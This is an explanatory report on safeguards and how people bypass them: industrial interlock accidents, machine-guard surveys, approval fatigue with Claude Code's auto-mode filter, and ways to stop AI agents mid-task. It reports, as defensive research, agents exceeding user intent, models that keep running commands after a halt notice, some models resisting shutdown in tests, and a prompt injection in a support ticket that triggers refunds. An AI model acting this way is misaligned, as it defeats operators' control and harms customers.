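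Let *s* be the number of false signals one sensor gives per year and *r* the time, in years, it takes to repair a sensor. Two sensors in 1oo2 produce 2*s* false trips a year. In 2oo3, a false trip happens when one of the three sensors gives a false signal and one of the other two does the same before the first is repaired, so the rate is 3*s* × 2*s* × *r*, or 6*s*²*r*.

The examples below assume that a sensor fails unnoticed once every 50 years and gives a false signal once every 10 years, that technicians test it yearly, and that a repair takes three days.

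| Voting | Probability of failure on demand | Example | False trips per year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λ*T*/2 | 1 in 100 | *s* | one in 10 years |
| 1oo2 | (λ*T*)²/3 | 1 in 7,500 | 2*s* | one in 5 years |
| 2oo3 | (λ*T*)² | 1 in 2,500 | 6*s*²*r* | one in about 2,000 years |

This is why engineers often choose two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting where a shutdown is expensive. It also lets a technician take one sensor out for testing while the other two still protect the plant, which removes one common reason for bypassing the safeguard.

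Common causes make these simplified formulas inaccurate too, because the formulas assume independent failures. If 5 per cent of dangerous failures disable all the sensors together, the chance of finding them all dead is at least 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, and adding more identical sensors will not lower that minimum. If 5 per cent of false signals are shared as well, the 2oo3 group trips falsely about once every 180 years instead of once every 2,000.

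The comparison with filters is only rough. A dead sensor fails a test and a technician replaces it, but a filter that cannot recognise some kind of harmful action may be working as designed, and it will miss that kind every time.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Whether fifty false blocks a day are too many depends on what they cost. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *C* the harm done by a needless stop, *H* the harm if nobody intervenes, and *R* the harm that remains after a justified stop. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pH*. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C* + *pR*. Stopping is therefore better when

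*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C* + *pR*,

which rearranges, provided that stopping does some good, to

*p* > *p*\* = *C* / (*C* + *H* − *R*).

For the agent that pays a company's suppliers, holding a legitimate payment costs 20 euros of staff time. A fraudulent payment loses the company 4,200 euros if it goes through and costs 200 euros to investigate if the filter holds it, so holding it saves 4,000 euros. A hold is therefore worth making when the chance of fraud is above 20 / 4,020, or about 0.5 per cent. Only 1.9 per cent of the payments the single filter blocks are fraudulent, but that is above the threshold, so its blocks are worth making on average. If each false hold also led to a late-payment penalty and cost 300 euros in all, the threshold would be about 7 per cent, and the filter would cost more than it saved.

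If a stop comes too late to prevent anything, *R* equals *H* and the threshold rises to 100 per cent. The formula also shows that a designer can improve a filter without making it more accurate, by making its mistakes less damaging.

But the formula treats each decision separately and ignores who does the extra work. At 20 euros each, fifty false holds cost the company 1,000 euros a day, but the filter saves it about 3,800. The clerk has to release fifty legitimate payments a day to catch about one fraud, and gets none of the saving. If the clerk switches the filter off, the company loses the whole saving. *C* should therefore include the chance that one more false block leads someone to disable the filter, which is hard to estimate.

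### An interlock that blocked every normal start

Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, made the pesticide methomyl. A vessel called the residue treater destroyed leftover methomyl by breaking it down in hot solvent, a reaction that gives off heat. Operators had to first add clean solvent and heat it to about 135 °C, so that methomyl would decompose as fast as it arrived and not build up. An interlock kept the feed valve shut until the vessel was hot enough.

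Operators told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that the heater reached only about 130 °C, which was below the target temperature. So when the solvent was within 5 or 10 degrees of the target, some of them bypassed the interlock, opened the valve by hand, and let the reaction supply the remaining heat. This did no harm when the vessel was full of hot solvent, and it became routine. In testimony to Congress, the chairman of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2009) called the practice "longstanding" and said that Bayer's managers and engineers knew of it.

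On 28 August 2008 the staff were restarting the unit after a long shutdown, with a new control system and many faults to deal with. They never added the clean solvent. The operators bypassed the temperature interlock, as some were used to doing, and programmers had also left the circulation flow interlock bypassed. The vessel filled with waste containing far more methomyl than its designers had allowed for. The reaction ran away and the vessel burst, killing two workers and injuring eight.

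The temperature interlock would probably have prevented this, because the nearly empty vessel, with no hot solvent, was far below 135 °C. The operators had reasonably concluded that the last five degrees didn't matter, but bypassing the interlock also removed its protection against a mistake they had not considered. A lower trip point or a bigger heater would have let them start the unit with the interlock on.

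The same unit had a monitor that sampled the air at 16 points for methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. In May 2008 it began giving false alarms. Technicians had not solved the problem by August, and the unit started up with the monitor out of service. After the explosion, Bayer's emergency staff assumed the monitor was working and said no methyl isocyanate had escaped, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011). A tank holding 13,800 pounds of methyl isocyanate stood about 80 feet from the vessel.

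### A true block that looked like a fault

Formosa Plastics made PVC at Illiopolis, Illinois, by heating vinyl chloride, a flammable gas, in pressurised reactors. After each batch an operator washed out the reactor and drained the water through a valve at the bottom. An interlock held this valve shut whenever the reactor pressure was above 10 pounds per square inch.

The plant's previous owner, Borden Chemical, had deliberately provided a way to bypass the interlock. If a reaction got out of control, operators might need to open the bottom valve under pressure and connect the reactor to an empty one. Borden fitted the valve's air lines with quick-release couplings so an operator could attach an emergency air hose and force the valve open. The rules required a supervisor's permission, but the supervisor did not have to be there, and nothing showed that anyone had used the hose.

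On 23 April 2004 an operator cleaning one reactor apparently walked to the one in the same position in a different group of four. The bottom valve would not open, because this reactor was running at about 70 pounds per square inch. The operator had no radio, and the pressure readings were upstairs. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) concludes that he probably thought the valve was faulty and connected the hose. The escaping vinyl chloride exploded within minutes, killing five workers and severely injuring three. The operator was among the dead, so investigators based this account on the positions in which they found the valves and hoses.

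A hazard review in 1992 recommended that a supervisor witness every bypass and that the hose require a supervisor's key, but Borden did neither. Two months before the explosion, another operator at the plant had used the hose without permission and emptied a running reactor into a tank. Formosa set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass, but the staff met several times and could not agree on a design.

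Keys alone do not solve the problem. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, each bottom valve had two locks. The cleaning operator held one key and the control room operator held the other, so opening a valve required both of them. In May 2005 the control room operator gave the second key to the cleaning operator, who could then open a valve alone. The cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor and opened both locks.

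### A password and no gas sensor

Sterigenics sterilised medical products in Ontario, California, with ethylene oxide, a toxic and explosive gas. At the end of each cycle a pump drew most of the gas out of the chamber, and repeated washes with nitrogen or air removed the rest. The door was safe to open only after these washes, because opening it also opened a vent to a pollution-control device with a naked flame.

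On 19 August 2004, technicians looking for a fault in one chamber found nothing wrong and ran a final test with 125 pounds of gas. They were eager to return the chamber to use and asked to skip the washes, reasoning that with no products inside, the first evacuation had already removed the dangerous gas. Their supervisor agreed and told one of them the password.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006), the first evacuation removes only about 60 per cent of the gas, so roughly 50 pounds remained. When the technician opened the door, the vent carried gas to the flame. The flame flashed back and blew the chamber apart, and flying glass injured four people in the control room. Three to seven people normally worked near the chambers, but none were there then.

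The password ensured that a supervisor approved the bypass. But the chamber had no instrument to measure the gas, so the supervisor knew no more than the technicians did about what the chamber contained. A second person's approval adds little protection if that person has the same information and makes the same inference.

Of these three accidents, only Bayer's resulted directly from a safeguard that kept interrupting normal work. At Formosa, the interlock worked correctly, but the operator probably thought the valve was broken. The Sterigenics technicians bypassed their safeguard to save time. False trips are one of several reasons people bypass safeguards, and they also make it easier to mistake a correct block for a false one.

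### How often people defeat machine guards

Between 2003 and 2005, the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, studied how often people bypass guards on factory machines. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes the study's two questionnaires. One asked safety experts to estimate how often tampering occurs, and the other recorded individual cases in detail.

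*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) describes a general questionnaire that drew 940 replies, mostly from inspectors and safety engineers attending training centres. Respondents estimated that people had defeated 14 per cent of protective devices in metalworking firms permanently and another 23 per cent temporarily. Inspectors also analysed 202 actual cases and asked the operators for their views. Operators rated the added danger much lower than the inspectors did. On some machines, certain tasks were impossible without defeating a guard.

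The total of 37 per cent is an average of expert opinion, not a count of guards. It is also unclear whether it refers to protective devices or machines, a distinction that matters because one machine can have several guards. Lüken and colleagues apply it to protective devices, while a press release from the DGUV, the umbrella body for German accident insurance, applies it to machines. The detailed cases are better evidence about causes. Most of the machines were recent models that carried the European safety mark, and some suppliers had explained how to defeat the guards or even provided the tools.

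A follow-up survey from 2020 to 2022 drew 839 replies. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* estimates that safeguards are defeated on an average of 27.2 per cent of machines, 10 per cent of them permanently. This does not show that tampering has fallen since 2006, because the new survey covered many more industries. In wood and metalworking, the estimate was 39.6 per cent. The organisers recruited respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media, which may have attracted people who already cared about the problem.

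The answers about tasks are more useful to a designer. Asked when people most often defeat safeguards, 63.3 per cent of respondents named fault-finding, and about half named setting up and repair. In these jobs a worker often needs to watch a machine move with its guard open. If the manufacturer has provided no safe way to do this, the worker will defeat the safeguard. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) draws the same conclusion from the earlier study.

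The type of guard mattered too. About 45 per cent of respondents said people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors, compared with 15 per cent for devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in. The DGUV attributes the difference to light barriers hindering work less. This is consistent with nuisance leading to bypassing, but neither survey measured false trips, so neither shows how fast bypassing increases with them.

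Managers often know that safeguards have been defeated. Just over half of the respondents knew of a case that a superior had also known about. Where superiors tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. Managers' tolerance may encourage tampering, or frequent tampering may be harder for them to overlook. In a small British study of machine tools, summarised by the HSE, the national safety regulator, both managers and operators considered defeating interlocks normal, although the HSE warns that the finding may not generalise.

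### Conditions for a permitted bypass

Some bypasses are necessary, so the standards allow them under certain conditions. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 allows a plant to keep running with part of its safety system bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures make up for the lost protection. Someone has to authorise each bypass and log it, and there must be an indication that it is active.

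The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) has similar advice, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board repeated after Illiopolis. A company should have a formal bypass policy. Its procedures should require people to

- monitor the process while the interlock is out of action,
- analyse whether the method of bypassing is appropriate,
- set a time limit, and
- document the bypass and tell everyone it affects.

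Formosa's other American plants adopted rules of this kind after the explosion. A manager has to sign a written permit that names the alternative safeguards, and someone has to reassess the bypass every 24 hours.

The bypasses in all three accidents would have broken these conditions. The hose at Formosa left no trace, nobody at Sterigenics could monitor the gas, and Bayer's habit had no end date. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2017) also records a recommendation that Bayer's hazard reviews examine the risk that people will bypass safeguards on purpose. This is sensible because reviewers who assume every interlock is switched on will underestimate the danger.

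AIChE, the CCPS's parent institute, warns that a bypass may have no visible consequence. If the danger arises only once in ten years on average, a plant that runs for a month without its trip has a better than 99 per cent chance of not needing it. The staff may then conclude that the trip was unnecessary.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, so the user served as the action filter. Users who got tired of the prompts could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes some effort to set up, or start it with a setting that skipped all prompts.

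Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts, and says that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 users accepted 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99 per cent of them. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which is stronger evidence about their attention. They evidently do read some requests, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

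Many users had gone further and removed the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Like the hose at Illiopolis, these bypasses were easy to use. Users could also authorise them on their own, whereas a plant would require a second signature.

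To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

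Fatigue seems to explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but 83 per cent of testers approved a dangerous command even after seeing few prompts or none. Some may not have known enough to recognise the danger, and others may have been careless because the code was not theirs and they had nothing to lose. Anthropic sells the automatic filter it was comparing with these testers, so an independent repeat on people's own projects would be valuable.

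### A filter whose mistakes are cheap

The filter, called auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the trial. That figure means little without knowing how often the filter also blocks safe commands, since a filter that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. Anthropic's engineering article gives error rates for an earlier version.

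That version works in two stages. A language model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons at length. The harness blocks the action only if both stages flag it.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

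Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and the second stage cut them from about 850 to 40. The miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The complete filter missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, so its performance depends a good deal on the type of harm.

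In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, for instance, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Both stages of the filter use the user's messages and the agent's actions, and neither has information that would settle what the user meant. They can therefore make the same mistake, which makes two filters less useful than their separate error rates suggest.

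Anthropic also reduced the harm done by a false block, the *C* in the threshold formula. The session continues, and the harness returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent can then usually recover from a false block with one retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness hands the decision to a person, or ends the process if nobody is there to ask. This relies on the agent to respect the refusal, and even a single block can do damage if it interrupts the wrong step.

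Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its engineers concede that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action.

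### The strict filter that people turn off

The value of a filter depends on how much of the time it is on. Take the pair of independent filters that blocks when either objects. It catches 99.75 per cent of harmful actions and makes about 100 false blocks a day. If its users get tired of it and switch it off 30 per cent of the time, it catches

0.70 × 99.75 ≈ 70 per cent.

The looser pair, which blocks only when both flag a problem, makes one false block every four days. It catches 90.25 per cent if users never switch it off. The stricter rule catches less than that once people disable it more than 9.5 per cent of the time, or a little over two hours a day.

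Anthropic's measured rates lead to a similar conclusion. The quick stage alone catches 93.4 per cent and the complete filter 83 per cent, so the quick stage would protect users better only if they kept it on at least 89 per cent of the time. That seems unlikely with 850 false blocks in every 10,000 actions. The 30 per cent in the example is illustrative, but it's close to the estimates for German machines and to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that began with prompts bypassed.

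These sums assume that harmful actions are spread evenly over the day. If users switch the filter off only for routine jobs that they know are safe, they lose much less than 30 per cent of the protection. But factory workers most often defeat guards while finding faults and setting up machines, when their hands are near moving parts. If half of an agent's harmful actions fall within the 30 per cent of the time when its filter is off, the strict filter catches only about 50 per cent of them. A log of when users disable the filter, and of what the agent does while it is off, would show which case applies.

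## What is left behind when an AI agent is stopped mid-task?

An action filter blocks an action before it happens, which leaves the outside world unchanged. A kill switch usually stops the agent later, when it has completed some actions but not others. The effects of the completed actions remain in other companies' systems, and stopping the agent may also remove the means of correcting them.

An online shop might use an agent to handle its orders. When a customer buys a coffee machine for 180 euros, the agent reserves a machine in the warehouse, charges the customer's card, books a courier and emails a confirmation. If an operator stops the agent just after the charge, the customer has paid but received no confirmation, and the warehouse is holding a machine that no courier has been booked to collect.

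Stopping a busy agent would leave several orders charged but with no courier booked. If the agent takes a new order every 10 seconds, works on many at once, and books the courier 20 seconds after charging the customer, then on average 20 / 10 = 2 orders are in this state at any moment. If each order also has to wait ten minutes for a person to approve the shipment, the average rises to about 60.

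### Four ways to stop the order

The operator can kill the process, which makes the computer end the harness at once. The warehouse reservation and the bank charge still stand. Anything the harness held only in memory is lost, possibly including the fact that it had charged the card. If the stop comes a moment earlier, while the bank is still handling the charge, the charge is an in-flight action, meaning one that the agent has issued but that has not finished. The bank may complete it after the harness has gone, and nobody will receive the reply. An operator who then restarts the agent on the unfinished order may charge the customer twice.

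Revoking the agent's credentials prevents new charges even if the process survives or someone starts another copy. But it also stops the shop from issuing the refund, releasing the reserved machine and emailing an apology, because these use the same accounts. The shop can avoid this by creating a separate clean-up credential that the agent cannot use. This credential should permit little more than refunding recorded charges to the original card and releasing reserved stock.

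The operator can also pause the agent and keep its state. The harness records the completed steps, starts no new ones and keeps the agent's credentials, so that someone can later resume or reverse the order. How long the pause is safe depends on the other companies. If the warehouse reserves stock for only an hour, it may then sell the machine to someone else while the shop still has the customer's money. A paused order therefore needs a time limit, like the cracking unit in Safe Park.

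Finally, the system can finish the order or compensate for it before shutting down. Finishing means booking the courier and sending the email. Compensating means cancelling the effect of a completed action with a second one, in this case a refund. Either option leaves less unresolved than the other methods, but takes time and needs a working harness, valid credentials and outside services that respond. Finishing is also the wrong choice if the operator stopped the agent because it was charging the wrong people. In that case, using ordinary code with a fixed list of repairs is safer than letting the same model choose them.

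These methods correspond roughly to the stop categories for machines. Killing the process is a category 0 stop. Revoking credentials is similar because it removes the agent's power to act, although the process is still running. Finishing or compensating before shutdown is a category 1 stop, and pausing with state and credentials intact is a category 2 stop.

Software has no physical resting state, but a designer can approximate one with commitments that expire, which are probably the closest software comes to the spring on a shutdown valve. For example, the shop can ask the bank for an authorisation, which sets the money aside without taking it, and collect the money when the parcel leaves. If the agent is stopped in between, the authorisation and the stock reservation both lapse automatically after a while.

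### Where the stop acts

The operator also has to choose which part of the system to stop. Perez lists six parts: the model, its connections to tools and services, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. The table applies the first four to the order and adds a row for credentials, which Perez treats as one way of halting the harness.

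| Where the stop acts | What it prevents | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | New requests from the model | Requests the harness has already received or sent, such as the charge |
| Connection to one tool | Further use of that tool | Retries, or attempts through another tool or channel |
| Credentials | New actions that need them | The harness itself, and any charge the bank has already accepted |
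| Harness's server | That copy of the harness | The charge at the bank, and any copy of the harness that starts elsewhere |
| Model's servers | Answers from the model | The harness, including tool calls it has already issued |

Cutting the electricity stops only the local machines, and it may corrupt the logs needed to find out which customers had paid. Wherever the operator stops the agent, the reservation and the charge remain, because they are recorded in systems that the stop does not affect.

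A different company usually controls each site. The shop can close its own accounts and shut down the server it rents, but only the model's provider can stop the model. Agents can also affect one another through shared storage. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a repository of software components that they were supposed to read but not change, and Perez notes that someone could also have intervened there. If several agents at the shop take jobs from one queue, stopping the agent that wrote a job does not stop another from carrying it out.

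Practices for permanently shutting down agents are still immature. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) do not cover retirement in their companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research. They write that future work should study how to revoke an agent's credentials, end its sub-agents and background tasks, release its computing resources and preserve evidence for auditors.

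### Pauses that stop only one branch

Most developers build a harness from a framework, a library of ready-made parts that usually includes controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out an agent. Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, examined whether these controls do what their names suggest. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out four promises that such a control implies:

1. While a person is deciding whether to approve an action, none of the run's actions that need approval takes effect.
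2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
3. When the run resumes, it does not repeat an action it has already completed.
4. Once the framework reports that a run has stopped or timed out, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action counts as having taken effect once the tool can no longer take it back by itself, such as when it hands an email over for delivery. Khan infers the four promises from the names of the controls, the frameworks' documentation and common advice to developers. LangGraph, one of the frameworks, describes its control as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points", which a reader would take to mean pausing the whole workflow. But no framework guarantees all four in a formal specification, so Khan calls the failures a mismatch with what operators expect and leaves open whether each one is a bug.

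The tests were meant to show what a framework does with a given set of requests, so they used no AI model, which would only have added randomness. For each promise, Khan wrote a very small workflow in each framework, used a log line to represent each outside effect, and decided beforehand what would count as a failure.

The most serious failure is what Khan calls the sibling leak. Suppose the shop requires a manager to approve each shipment, and the model asks in a single turn to book the courier and to email the customer that the parcel is on its way. The framework runs the two requests on parallel branches. The approval step pauses only the courier booking, so the email is still sent. If the manager then rejects the shipment, the customer has already been told that the parcel is on its way. The leak occurred in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. The sixth, CrewAI,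 asks for human feedback only after the tool has run.

| Framework | Effect during approval pause | Repeated effect after resuming | Effect after cancellation | Effect after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
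| CrewAI | No prior approval | Not tested | Yes | Timeout reported late, after the effect |

A larger test on LangGraph showed which actions still take effect while a workflow is paused for approval. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows, each with one approval step. All 577 actions that LangGraph had scheduled for the same step as the approval took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path did, and neither did any of the 331 on parallel paths that were due in a later step. A developer can therefore hold an action back during the pause by explicitly ordering it after the approval in the workflow.

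A manager who responded faster still couldn't stop the action, because the framework completes it before returning control to anyone who could reject it. In a demonstration with a real web request, the request arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. When Khan varied the pause before the rejection from zero to two seconds, the action went through every time.

Repeated effects have a different cause. When a LangGraph workflow resumes, it runs the interrupted step again from the beginning. If one step charges the card and then asks a manager to approve the shipment, the workflow charges the card again when the manager approves. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, so a developer who has read it can put the charge in a separate, earlier step. Three of the other frameworks save the results of completed work and don't repeat it.

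Whether a cancellation works can depend on how a programmer wrote the tool. In Python, a call that waits for a bank's reply often runs on a separate thread. The framework reports the cancellation while the thread keeps running, and the charge appears later. Tools written in Python's asynchronous style stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. The equivalent JavaScript code did not, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt that kind of task. An operator who presses "cancel" cannot see how the tool was written or whether it is still running.

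The timeout results show that designers can avoid some of these failures. OpenAI's framework refuses to attach its own time limit to a tool it cannot interrupt, so the developer learns of the problem before the agent runs. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline and reports the timeout only once the action has taken effect.

Some developers would respond by moving to a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a workflow can survive a crash. Khan ran the same tests on one of these, Temporal. It did not repeat completed actions, even after Khan shut down the program doing the work and started another. But actions still took effect during an approval pause and after a timeout. They also took effect after a cancellation if the tool did not regularly check in with the engine. An informed user would expect this behavior, because Temporal's documentation describes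 cancellation as cooperative and does not imply that a wait on one branch pauses the others.

### How often does the leak happen?

To find out whether real models trigger the leak, Khan connected four of them to LangGraph and gave each the same three tasks, which had seemed likely to cause it, 100 times per task. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, or 18 per cent, an action that should have waited took effect while the system was waiting for approval. The rate was 44 per cent for GPT-4o, 19 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, 9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for DeepSeek's model.

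The leak occurred every time a model put the consequential request in the same turn as a harmless one, such as a lookup. This is not very surprising, because Khan's workflow placed the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another, an arrangement that earlier tests had already shown to leak. The live runs add a measure of how often models combine requests in this way, which depends on the model and the task. Khan repeated the GPT-4o runs on LlamaIndex and LangGraph.js and found similar rates, 40 and 48 per cent.

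It is also easy to mismeasure how often models combine requests. In a separate study with ten tasks, Khan reached the models through a shared service, and three of them almost never combined a consequential request with a harmless one. A check with only harmless lookups showed that they did not combine those either, so the result was not evidence of caution. When Khan used another provider for Llama, the model combined the requests in about 90 per cent of the counted runs on one task.

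The leak nearly disappears on more natural tasks. τ-bench, a benchmark written by other researchers, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o and Claude used tools in 431 turns of these conversations, and 71 of those turns included an action that would need approval. None of the 71 also included a harmless lookup, the combination that caused the leaks in the live runs. With so few cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent. But GPT-4o put two or more consequential actions into one turn in 9 of its 52 cases. This could be worse, because approving or rejecting one action would not hold back the others.

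Models seem to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time, unless the task calls for two independent consequential actions. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs of that kind, such as deploying software and notifying a team, and it requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are fairly common. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two consequential changes. Shipping a parcel and telling the customer is also a job of this kind, so the τ-bench result should give the shop little reassurance.

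An attacker can also produce the combination deliberately. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket and ran four models on it, 100 times each. The models requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 121 of the 400 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 95 of these and Gemini 3.5 Flash for none. In all 121, the refund went out during the approval pause.

Evidence from real use is thinner. Khan searched the frameworks' public bug trackers and found 13 incidents that users had reported independently. Six involved work that ran again after a pause, five involved several approvals pending at once, and two involved runs that continued after someone cancelled them. No user reported an action taking effect while they were still deciding whether to approve it. People may not notice when this happens, since an email sent a second before a rejection looks much like one sent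 a second after. The reports support the findings on repeats and cancellations better than the finding on leaks. They can't be used to estimate how often any of these failures occur, because nobody knows how many runs went well.

### A gate that every effect must pass

The failures arise in the framework's own scheduling, so Khan's remedy is a separate program called SoundGate. Before the harness performs any outside action, it submits the action to the gate with the name of the run and a key. The key is a label that stays the same if the workflow repeats the action, such as "charge for order 1187".

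The gate refuses an action if an operator has cancelled the run, if the gate has already released the same action in that run, or if someone has rejected it. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until a person decides. It releases everything else. The harness contacts the bank only after a release, so if a stray thread resumes after a cancellation, the gate refuses its action and the customer's card is not charged.

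With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. In 20 simulated retail conversations with automatic approval, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes that the agent submitted, each in about a millisecond. The wrapper that connects a tool to the gate is about 20 lines of Python.

All of this works only if every outside effect passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect the courier's booking tool, it works as before and the gate never receives its requests. Khan considers finding every tool that needs connecting in a large system the main burden of adopting the gate. Linux can enforce much of this condition by blocking all network connections from the agent's tools except those to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error on its first use, when a developer can notice and fix it. Actions that take another route, such as writing a file that a second program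 reads, need further restrictions.

If the harness creates a new key for each attempt at the charge, the gate cannot recognise the second attempt as a repeat. Khan recommends building the key from the order itself or from the details of the request. Identifiers that the framework generates may change when a step runs again.

A gate adds failures of its own. If it stops working, it stops every action that depends on it, including refunds. Khan intends this for irreversible actions, but an outage can then delay the repair of an earlier stop. The gate also rejects all further actions from a cancelled run, so once the operator cancels the run for order 1187, the clean-up code has to submit the refund under a new run. While checking early versions of the gate, Khan found and fixed two faults, one of which could have released the same action twice. Khan designed both the gate and all its tests,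 so a trial by someone else would be useful.

The gate also cannot undo actions it has already allowed. In the stopped order, it would block the courier booking and the email, but the shop would still have the customer's 180 euros.

### Telling the agent to stop

Sending the agent a message telling it to stop would be simpler. Munirathinam (2026) tested this in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* with a harmless job in which an agent had to log in to a server, check its disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, and write a summary. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operator had halted the operation and that it should issue no more commands. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half. Munirathinam counted an agent as stopped only if it ran no further commands.

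GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of the 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the job. When the notice was in the command output, they never mentioned it in their final answers. When it was in the conversation, they mentioned it in all 20 trials, usually after finishing the work.

Developers want models to ignore instructions in a tool's output, because attackers can plant them there, so ignoring the notice when it appears there may be good behaviour. Carrying on after a clear message in the conversation is harder to defend. However, the remaining commands only read information, so finishing did no harm, and the experiment doesn't show what these models would do if the next step were a payment.

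The result also varies between models. Munirathinam repeated the test with the notice in the command output, using GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none of 20 trials, whereas Gemini stopped in 16. Gemini finished the job every time when there was no notice, so it was responding to the halt. Yet Gemini was the less compliant model in another test, which presented a notice forbidding automated access before the work began. It withdrew in 11 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20. A model's response to one kind of stop is evidently a poor guide to its response to another. These are also older models, and with only 20 trials, Gemini's true stopping rate in the first test could be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent.

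Munirathinam then built the stop into the harness, using a small program that scanned every tool result for the halt notice and ended the agent's loop as soon as it found one. On a simulated task with six models, the program stopped the agent in all 120 trials with a notice and never triggered in the 60 trials without one. Without the program, the same models stopped in 28 of 120 trials and took a total of 195 further actions after receiving the notice. Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28 stops.

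Munirathinam acknowledges that the perfect score follows from the design, because the model gets no further turn. The score shows that the program worked with the way each of the six models calls tools. The program would not stop a tool that runs outside the loop or a charge that the bank was already processing. Since the program reacts to text in a tool's output, anyone who can write that text can stop the agent, unless the harness also checks where the notice came from.

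With the written notice, Munirathinam's specification lets a halted agent do the minimum needed to leave things in a safe state before it reports back. The interceptor ends the loop without that step, so if the agent has just charged a card, the charge stays in place. Code outside the loop has to do any clean-up.

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so the stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation. The shop can still message the agent first, and a cooperative agent may use the time to report which orders are incomplete. The harness should then end the loop after a fixed interval, whatever the model produces.

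### Reversing the completed steps

Engineers who build systems that span several databases or companies have long used a pattern called a saga. They divide a job into steps and write a compensation for each one. If the job stops partway, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps, starting with the latest. For the stopped order, that means refunding the charge and then releasing the reserved machine.

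The reverse order helps if the clean-up also fails halfway. A shop that refunds the customer but then fails to release the machine is left with idle stock. If it releases the machine first and then fails to refund the customer, it has kept their money for a machine it may already have sold to someone else.

A database can roll back unfinished changes by discarding them before other users see them, which leaves no trace. That works when one system controls all the changes, but no single system controls the warehouse, the bank, the courier and the customer's inbox. Compensation is a new action meant to offset an earlier one, and some of the earlier action's effects usually remain.

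| Step | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a machine | Release it | Another customer saw "out of stock" and went elsewhere |
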